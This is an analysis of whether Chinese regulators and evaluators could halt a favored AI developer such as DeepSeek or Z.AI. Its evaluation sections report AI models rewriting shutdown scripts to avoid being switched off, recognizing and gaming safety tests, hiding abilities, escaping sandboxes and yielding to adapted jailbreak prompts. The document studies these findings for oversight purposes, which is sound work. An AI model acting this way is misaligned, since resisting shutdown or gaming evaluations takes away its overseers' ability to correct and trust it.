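# Whether a Chinese state evaluator could halt a favored domestic AI developer

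## The Chinese bodies involved and what a halt would stop

Several party and state bodies share the work of governing artificial intelligence in China. Some test AI models, others write technical standards, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, reviews AI services before companies offer them to the public. The leadership also wants Chinese AI companies to succeed without American technology, a goal that can conflict with regulating them. If a state-linked tester found that a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba was dangerous, the finding might or might not lead to an order that stopped the company.

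Provisionally, Beijing can stop a company quickly, but no body known to outsiders has both the skill to judge a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and the power to stop one. On July 2, 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in a New York share listing, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company. The CAC suspended new user registrations during the review and soon ordered the removal of Didi's app. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a profile by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives this sequence. The CAC cited possible risks to data and national security but did not specify them.

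The evidence that the agencies with authority lack technical skill is weaker. It rests largely on Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a mid-2026 think-tank analysis of the planned talks between the United States and China on AI safety. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the institutions that know most about testing models tend to lack authority, while the agencies with authority lack the specialists to evaluate a frontier model. The United States has the same problem, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading American companies under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. The analysis draws on open sources and could have missed a secret arrangement, but Asia Society saw no sign that Chinese testing bodies had built the links with the police ministry that classified testing would need.

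Here a halt means a state order that stops a developer from training, releasing or offering a model. An evaluator is a body that tests models and reports the results, whether or not it can issue orders. A favored developer is a company whose success the leadership treats as a national interest, as shown by meetings, funding, procurement or praise.

Six developers matter most. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, shook financial markets in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi models. Z.AI, a start-up better known in China as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, ByteDance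 and Tencent have large businesses besides AI, which gives a regulator more ways to put pressure on them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI do little besides AI, so an order against their models would hit their main business.

### Testing, standard-writing and regulating

The testers, the standard-writers and the regulator have very different powers. A newcomer can easily mistake them for one system with a single chain of command because the same institutions appear throughout.

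The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the tester closest to the central government. It is a research institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes the industry, and so ranks below a ministry. CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its products and services, offers testing, certification and consulting to governments and companies, so part of its income probably comes from the companies whose products it tests. Those companies come to it by choice. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked AI safety bodies from the autumn of 2024, reports that several experts said firms take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps to sell a model. A bad score from CAICT can embarrass a company but does not oblige it to do anything.

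Much of CAICT's influence comes through decisions that others make. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and its senior staff represent the ministry's view of the industry, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018). At the time of that profile, it was also one of the outside technical bodies certified to take part in cybersecurity reviews of network products and services. This role is the closest CAICT comes to the kind of power the CAC used against Didi. CAICT may supply technical findings to a review, but someone else decides what to do with them.

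CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that organizers presented a slightly expanded version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and that DeepSeek was missing from that round. The reason for its absence is not public. Commitments of this kind depend on a company's consent.

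The Shanghai AI Laboratory is further removed from the central ministries. The Shanghai city government funds it, and if it is a national laboratory, as some unofficial sources say, it probably receives central funding too. It is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to do anything. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and in July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. It also builds its own models, and its stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, funded by the city of Beijing and the science ministry, has a similar double role. Building models probably helps both institutions learn to test them, but it also means that neither evaluates Chinese developers from outside the industry.

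TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the standards. Formally, it is a committee of the Standardization Administration of China, which the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency, runs. In practice, it seems to answer to the CAC. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, counts TC260 among the bodies directly under the CAC's authority, according to the online encyclopedia article *Cyberspace Administration of China*. An encyclopedia article is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Asia Society's account of the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 issued in September 2025 jointly with the national computer emergency response team and under CAC guidance.

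TC260 cannot order a company to do anything either. It has no inspectorate and borrows experts from other institutions, including CAICT. Some of its documents, including the Framework, are voluntary, while others gain force because a regulator relies on them. In February 2024, for example, it published a document on how to test generative AI services for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and forbidden political content. The CAC draws on that document when it reviews new services. So TC260 has a say in what a company must show before launch, but the CAC decides whether the company has met the requirements.

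Beijing set up the CAC in 2011 to tighten its management of the internet, according to the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021). The CAC is both a state agency and the working office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. In 2018 the party turned that body from a leading group into a higher-status commission, a change that DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* describes as more than cosmetic. The CAC formally ranks with the ministries and, like them, is funded from the state budget, but it also has what The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) describes as a direct line to the top leadership, which most ministries lack.

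The CAC can also give orders. Under rules from 2023, a company that wants to offer generative AI to the public must test its model for safety and submit it to the CAC before launch. This procedure, called filing (*beian*), ends when the service is added to an official list. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concludes that if anyone in China blocked the deployment of a model over safety concerns, such as an ability to copy itself or to help make biological weapons, it would likely be the CAC. That forecast is reasonable given the agency's powers, but the survey gives no example of the CAC doing this. The CAC developed as a censorship office and relies on the computer emergency response team and similar bodies for technical work. The filing procedure, as the survey describes it, does not require CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to take part.

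Other ministries also have relevant powers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top planning body, steers investment and computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Commerce controls exports, and the ministries of public security and state security deal with cybercrime and espionage. Any of them could find a reason to act against an AI company, but Asia Society found none that both specializes in the risks of frontier models and has authority across these fields.

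### Why CnAISDA does not fill the gap

From abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) looks like the body that should be able to halt an AI developer. A group of prominent Chinese experts launched it in February 2025, on the margins of the AI summit in Paris. They described it as China's version of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain and the United States set up in late 2023 to test advanced models. The Chinese Communist Party had called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024.

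The word "network" in CnAISDA's Chinese name describes it more accurately than "association" in its English name. It joins existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign counterparts and that it was not set up to test models at home. Several members do test models, under their own names and with their own money.

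According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA is a network because a single testing agency would have forced Beijing to choose among institutions with rival claims to the work, and might have led to binding safety requirements for domestic developers. A network for foreign engagement imposes no such requirements. In the second half of 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers, although an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described it as a network that does not test, but cited Singer's work for this, so the description is weaker confirmation than its date suggests. Asia Society also thought that talks with Washington might push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members with more authority. For now, CnAISDA is a forum that could advise the government about a bad test result but has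 no power over a developer.

### Training, release and service

An order to stop an AI company could stop a training run, a release, or a public service. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. A release makes the model available outside the company. This includes publishing open weights, the internal parameters that let anyone run and alter the model. A public service is a product such as a chatbot that Chinese users open on their phones.

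Beijing has shown that it can quickly restrict a company's services. It stopped Didi from registering new users and had its app removed from app stores, but neither measure kept Didi's engineers from writing software. The CAC's review of generative AI likewise applies when a company offers a product to the public, so it does not yet cover a developer that trains a model and uses it only in-house. A regulator who waits for the filing may not even know that the model exists.

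A halt could contain a model's weights only if it came before they were published. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. If the CAC had taken DeepSeek's chatbot offline a week later, copies already downloaded would have kept running on computers in other countries, where a Chinese order has no force. An order before publication could have prevented the release, but it would have required a test result by then and a legal basis that covers publishing a file as well as running a service.

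An order to halt a training run would not affect products already on the market. It would also require someone in government to know what the company is computing and why, which inspecting an app would not reveal.

Which of these orders would help depends on the danger. If officials worry about what a chatbot tells Chinese users about politics, closing the service is enough. But closing the service, the quickest of Beijing's powers, is the least useful against some of the risks that its own Framework lists. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, closing the service does little once others have the weights. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it, could begin on the developer's own machines before any release.

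### Five steps from a test to a halt

For a bad result to end in a halt, five things have to happen.

1. Someone tests the model for the danger in question, with enough access and skill that officials believe the result.
2. A threshold settles which results are bad enough to act on. Without one, the developer can always argue that the finding is tolerable.
3. A state body has legal power over the thing that needs stopping, be it the training, the release or the service.
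4. Someone with enough rank decides to use that power against a company that other parts of the state are helping.
5. The leadership keeps to the decision when the costs arrive, in lost revenue and in ground lost to American competitors.

The rest follows this order, and then turns to what Beijing has done to leading companies.

CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models, TC260 can write a threshold, and the CAC can take a service offline, but leaders above all of them would probably decide whether to do that to a national champion. A finding therefore has to pass through several groups, and it can stall at any of them without anyone openly rejecting it.

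A halt for other reasons needs fewer steps. The CAC acted against Didi without publishing a test result or naming a threshold. Cases like this are good evidence that the Chinese state is legally able and willing to stop a celebrated company, but much weaker evidence that it would do so because an evaluator found a problem with a model.

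## How Chinese evaluators test models

If a bad test result ever led to a halt, the test would probably come from CAICT. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in the summer of 2025. He later wrote in *ChinAI #343*, an issue of his newsletter, that only CAICT seemed to keep its benchmark up to date. CAICT launched the benchmark in April 2024 and has since tested models and AI products in rounds.

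### How a CAICT evaluation works

CAICT begins a round of testing by announcing the categories it plans to test and inviting companies to register. Ding's *ChinAI #351* (2026) describes the first round of 2026, in which CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, issue certificates and publicize the results. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance helps recruit companies. Ding mentions no penalty for not registering. Companies have more reason to register if they expect a good mark, so the results may make the industry look better than it is.

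A developer's refusal matters less when its model has open weights, because anyone, including CAICT, can download it. The 15 coding models that CAICT graded in 2025 all had open weights, so it could have tested them without asking their developers. It is unclear whether CAICT asked.

Evaluators can also inspect the whole of an open-weight model, but only what the company chooses to share of a closed one. In describing the 2026 round, Ding does not specify what a registered company must hand over. The 2025 coding tests, as published, scored what models wrote in response to requests, which requires only an ordinary customer's access.

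CAICT released those coding results in July 2025 and published them in full that November. They covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.AI's GLM family. Concordia AI, the consultancy that worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on its risk framework, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* that the testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. The models had to write programs from requests in words (text-to-code), rewrite existing programs (code-to-code) and describe programs in words (code-to-text).

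The text-to-code results were the worst. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. When testers disguised a harmful request with more advanced prompting techniques, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7 percent of the time. The code-to-text tasks also produced errors, but CAICT thought these had less potential for misuse.

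CAICT then put each model into one of four risk classes. It rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk, and rated the group as a whole medium risk. Neither newsletter mentions anything a developer must do when its model is rated high risk, so the rating is a grade and falls short of the threshold that a halt would need.

### Whose models did badly

CAICT named the three companies and said how many models each had in the test. According to Ding, who reproduced the scores of the two high-risk models, CAICT did not give most of the results by name. Alibaba's Qwen models made up nine of the 15 tested, and only four of the 15 were rated better than medium risk, so at least five Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk. We can't draw a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Z.AI, because either company's models could all have been among the four.

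Evaluators do name the model in a few findings. CAICT and Ant Group, the payments company, jointly tested the largest version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk. Its report also described a finding by Peking University researchers that a short, harmless-looking prompt about paths in a tree could trap R1 in endless reasoning. But when CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent under attack, it said only that the model was domestic and released in 2025. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether CAICT has a rule about naming models. It is evidently willing to name DeepSeek over political content or software bugs, despite the company's prominence.

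Neither Ding nor Concordia reports that a high-risk rating harmed a company, and DeepSeek and Z.AI have both released newer models since. The models' anonymity probably contributes to this, because customers who read the report cannot identify and avoid the two worst models, and journalists cannot question their makers. But CAICT knows which models they were and could tell its parent ministry privately, so the lack of a public consequence is only modest evidence that nobody in government reacted.

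Chinese testers have had more visible effects on software that no favored developer owned. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as an agent on a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes warnings from MIIT's vulnerability database, the national computer emergency response team and the Ministry of State Security. Researchers from CAICT and two universities reported a vulnerability in the program and published a patch. Officials then issued guidance on installing and running OpenClaw safely, and the industry alliance began security tests of the cloud platforms that host it. Chinese agencies can therefore act on a technical finding within weeks, but in this case they warned users and fixed the software, and Concordia does not report a ban.

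### Where loss of control ranks

The full coding results came out alongside a long CAICT report on AI safety, dated November 24, 2025. The report proposes ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control and the possibility of a very advanced AI becoming self-aware are a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. *AI Safety in China #24* points out that CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks.

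This is a reasonable way to divide a limited testing budget, since beginners could already get working attack code from these models about a third of the time, and no Chinese model had escaped anyone's control. But the method has a weakness. Loss of control is already rated near the top of the scale for severity, so it can rise in the ranking only if it becomes more likely or the technology matures. An evaluator that waits for those signs may start serious testing late, and it needs tests to notice them.

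The report also noted that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers.

CAICT's focus narrowed in 2025 and widened in 2026. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In 2025, the only material it published from the benchmark was a May update on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, and coding tests. On February 10, 2026, it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds a frontier category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests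 for AI agents and for particular sectors, such as energy and finance.

A benchmark can list a danger that no one has tested for. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and in spring 2026 Concordia did not know when CAICT would test for the frontier risks and publish the results. Ding highlighted coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing models from the announcement. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

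The ranking from November 2025 may already be out of date. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the CAC had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks by September 2026. If CAICT follows the CAC, it will have to test for risks that it has so far mostly listed rather than tested.

### Thresholds at the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Unlike CAICT's grades, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk framework sets thresholds: a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below both lines is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

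The laboratory has tested real models against these lines for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI that does AI research without control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. All the recent frontier models it tested were in the green or yellow zone. None crossed a red line, so the part of the framework that calls for a suspension has not been tested.

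Even a red result would have bound only the laboratory. The lines may matter more as a draft for official standards. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026, with a vice-chair from CAICT. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks.

The second version of the laboratory's framework keeps red and yellow lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Many of its safeguards assume that a developer can limit access to a model, watch how people use it or withdraw it. A developer can do none of these things once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote the document with Z.AI, one of the six developers.

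The document mainly argues that evaluators testing a model before release should raise the alarm earlier for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a closed model's owner can reduce some of the risk by adding a filter or banning a user after something goes wrong. To decide how much extra caution a release needs, Tse and colleagues consider where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it, but the red lines they borrow from the laboratory still include it.

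Z.AI had done something like this three months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14, 2026, Z.AI warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.AI published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and used the two weeks for an evaluation with vetted security partners. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for ongoing access to their models most capable of such attacks.

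This is the clearest case so far of a dangerous capability changing the release of a leading Chinese model. The developer found the problem, chose the remedy and decided how long it would last. The state has no role in either account. The delay shows that a Chinese company can tolerate holding back weights for safety reasons, at least for two weeks, but it reveals little about what would happen if the company did not want to wait.

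### Concordia's risk index and its test of DeepSeek

Concordia AI also runs its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from several countries with benchmarks and simulated attacks and gives each a risk index. Its first report, in late 2025, found that the highest recorded index had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of that report, describes the risk indexes of the American GPT and Claude families as stable and low in every field. Those of DeepSeek, Qwen and the models of MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, peaked early and then declined in some fields. American models were at least as capable at the time, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as abilities.

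Misuse safeguards had improved by the spring of 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform on July 19, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Within a month it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase could come from a new scoring method, since the platform had just changed versions. Concordia also set the threshold itself. Crossing it can worry a developer or an official, but neither is required to act on the index, because Concordia is a private organization.

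Concordia AI published its most detailed result on a Chinese company, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, on November 26, 2026. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the report states that the two sides agreed on the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. A consultancy that hopes for further commissions still has some reason to be lenient, but the published figures are unflattering enough to suggest that Concordia did not hide the main problems.

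The testers reached the model through its API, the connection that outside programs use, and could not see inside it. They compared it with its predecessor from the same year and with GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tried each of five dangers with and without additional guardrails, the filters that check what goes into and out of a model:

- In cyberattacks, the model could help people find and exploit weaknesses, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
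- In biology, it beat human baselines on selected benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- In chemistry, it knew a great deal but did not match the strongest models in the comparison.
- In manipulation, its covert attempts were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it avoided harmful persuasion more often, though still clearly less often than the other models did.
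- In loss of control, it had limited ability to copy or improve itself. Without guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, and with guardrails in 12 percent.

Overall, Concordia judged the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It was less satisfied with the model's safeguards. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the danger.

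The figures measured without guardrails matter most for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave the filters off. Even these figures may overstate the model's safety, because an attacker can also retrain the model to remove its safety training, and an evaluator working only through an API cannot test that.

The 40 percent figure is weak evidence that the model would resist a real shutdown, because Concordia found that the model often recognized standard tests of this kind, including the one on shutdown, as tests. Concordia advised caution in reading those results. DeepSeek does not appear to have changed or delayed anything because of the assessment, which came more than three months after the August date in the model's name.

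### What evaluators cannot see

That delay is typical. CAICT's coding tests also covered models that anyone could already download. Testing a model after its release can still inform customers and lead to a safer next version, but it comes too late to keep the weights private.

An outside evaluator also sees little of what a developer does with a model before releasing it. A company might use an unreleased model for months to write internal code or help train the next model. Neither CAICT's benchmark rounds nor a test through a public API would necessarily reveal this. If a model behaved dangerously inside the company, the state would probably learn of it from the company or an informant.

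Models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes even a well-timed evaluation harder to trust. In June 2026, a research laboratory in Singapore found that Chinese models' ability to recognize tests had risen within months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes one of the laboratory's examples, in which DeepSeek's V4 Pro was given a scenario and its reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass every evaluation a halt would depend on. Foreign governments also test Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute has reported a finding on the containment of Kimi K3.

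### How many models come with a published result

Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including all six developers that matter most here, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Only 31 of the releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine, or 1.1 percent, had one at or before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* adds that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 apparently had disclosures too vague to count.

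The total consists of 741 product models and 116 research models. The researchers recorded each model's release date, license and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to attack, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a company's general statement that it had evaluated its model. According to Arab48's *A Disclosure Gap in China's AI Safety Tests* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, they also did not count a flagship model's result for its smaller versions.

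These rules probably make the percentage look worse than the record for major launches. A company that tests its flagship and releases it in ten sizes gets credit for one model in ten. The count also goes back to 2021, before most developers anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their models differently. There was no equivalent count for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

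The rules are also generous because a model counts if it has a single figure on toxic language. A separate finding avoids both problems because it does not depend on the total. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek now covers all three, but it appeared after the count ended and long after the model's release.

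The industry alliance followed its voluntary December 2024 safety commitments with a set on AI agents, which 13 companies signed in February 2026. Seven months later, the great majority of model releases still had no published test result.

### Whether developers test in private

Developers can argue that they test their models without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis accepts this and claims only that it found no results in the documents it examined. There is some evidence that developers do run such tests. According to Arab48, DeepSeek's public account of how it trains its models mentions safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk-management systems. Z.AI almost certainly measured GLM-5.3's hacking skills before issuing a warning about the model, and Concordia AI reports that ByteDance had set up a new safety department by October 2026. Companies that offer a public chatbot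 must also test it as part of the filing procedure.

So the leading developers very likely do some private testing, but it is much less certain that they test for the dangers that might justify a halt. DeepSeek's description does not connect any result to a particular model, and Z.AI's warning concerned hacking, a skill it had deliberately trained into GLM-5.3. Nothing comparable is public about how a Chinese developer tests its unreleased models for loss of control.

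Private tests could support a halt only if the results reached someone in government. The best evidence on whether they would comes from Ding's summary of an interview that Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gave to the Simon Institute, a policy organization. Zhang said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. The first to learn of an alarming result would therefore be the developer, which would also have the most to lose by reporting it.

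## What the AI Safety Governance Framework requires

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024, is the closest the central government has come to setting a threshold for a halt. It describes and grades the risks of AI and recommends measures against them. But it is guidance, and no grade in it legally obliges a developer to stop training, releasing or offering a model. Its contents create legal duties only when they are included in a standard that a regulation relies on.

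### Three versions in two years

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024. It was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's proposal for international cooperation on AI. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China called it the country's first framework of its kind and noted its substantial treatment of frontier risks. Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report, adds that the CAC coordinated the work and that the framework was the first Chinese text to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. TC260 did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

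Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted it with professional institutions, research organizations and leading companies. This version added to the loss-of-control scenario a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence before the AI seeks resources and power. It also made "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" a governance principle.

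The second version also changed how the Framework works. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from Europe's standardization expert in China, points to a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a move from a static list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in the text about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The text paired risks with countermeasures and called for a system of safety assessments.

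TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on September 14, 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the Xinhua news agency's website, the CAC guided the work. The notice lists two of the drafting bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technical Support Center. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part in all.

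The biggest change in version 3.0 is that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and robots each have their own risk category. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that the reason was that models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to performing tasks (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026, a Hangzhou news site's copy of the interview). An agent's actions on a network can now affect the physical world. Wen said version 1.0 had concentrated on flaws inside AI systems and dangers in their use, and 2.0 had added knock-on effects, such as those on jobs and ethics.

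TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides its measures in the same way. One chapter lists technical countermeasures for inherent risks (flaws in the system itself), application risks (dangers in use) and derivative risks (effects on society). Another covers what government and industry should do together. A third gives separate advice to model developers, application developers, and the applications' operators and users.

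### Loss of control, biology and shutdown in version 3.0

The 2024 Framework described loss of control as a possible future risk. Version 3.0 still treats escape from human control as a possible derivative risk, but it also lists related behavior among the inherent flaws of present models. A model pursuing a goal may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

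TC260 supports this with a box of cases attributed to industry reports. In some, a model ordered to shut down kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. In others, a model detected that it was being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what it had done. The box also describes a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to raise its score. TC260 names no model or company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, by AI agents from OpenAI.

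The preface goes further than the cases, describing early signs that models can improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. TC260 wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this self-improvement could exceed what humans can foresee and control. This concern is distinct from the concern about chatbots producing forbidden content, and it would apply to a developer's internal research before any product existed.

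The new text's discussion of stopping a system is mostly about the technical ability to do so. TC260 observes that models that resist shutdown raise new problems for "interruptibility", meaning whether a person can interrupt a system, and for the reliability of safety tests. An annex covers the whole working life of agents. According to OhmyNews's summary, an operator should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a human approve high-risk actions, and, when the agent is retired, revoke its credentials and end any processes still running.

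The AI Safety Governance Framework would help an operator switch off an agent that misbehaved, but it does not give a regulator grounds to order DeepSeek to end a training run. A company could follow all of it while continuing to develop a more dangerous model. The part closest to state action is the principle on loss of control, where TC260 calls for laws and systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to be set up so that AI always stays under human control.

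Biology is less prominent in version 3.0. Both earlier versions listed the danger of AI spreading the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The opening principles of 3.0 call for prompt measures against risks to human survival and for research into common rules on catastrophic AI risks, but do not mention biology. Xinhua's notice does not mention it either, so officials evidently did not consider it the new version's main news.

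Shortly before, the CAC had itself flagged biological risks and loss of control, according to a September 10, 2026 report by AI Safety in China. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, gave the warning about loss of control on September 1. Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes (closed test environments), get around safety limits and attack real production systems.

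Wang's statement matters more than CAICT's ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority ten months earlier, because the CAC can take a service offline. But his warning created no duty, and it may have been partly about American companies. In the same month, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure. Chinese models have also shown some of the behavior Wang described. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

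### How the Framework grades risk

TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore have a low grade when it answers questions about a shop's opening hours and a much higher one when it helps to run a power grid. The Framework has five grades, and TC260 wants stricter measures for higher grades.

Two of the three factors describe how a system is used, and only its level of intelligence concerns what the model can do. This suits a regulator that mostly deals with products, but it is less suited to the dangers that would justify stopping a training run or a release. An unreleased model that could help design a pathogen has few users and no obvious field of use, so it might receive a modest grade until it was too late to keep its weights private.

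The Framework's grades also differ from CAICT's risk classes and from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines. No public rule converts a "high risk" result from CAICT or a red result from the laboratory into a TC260 grade. An official who received such a result would have to decide which grade it matched, and the developer could dispute that decision.

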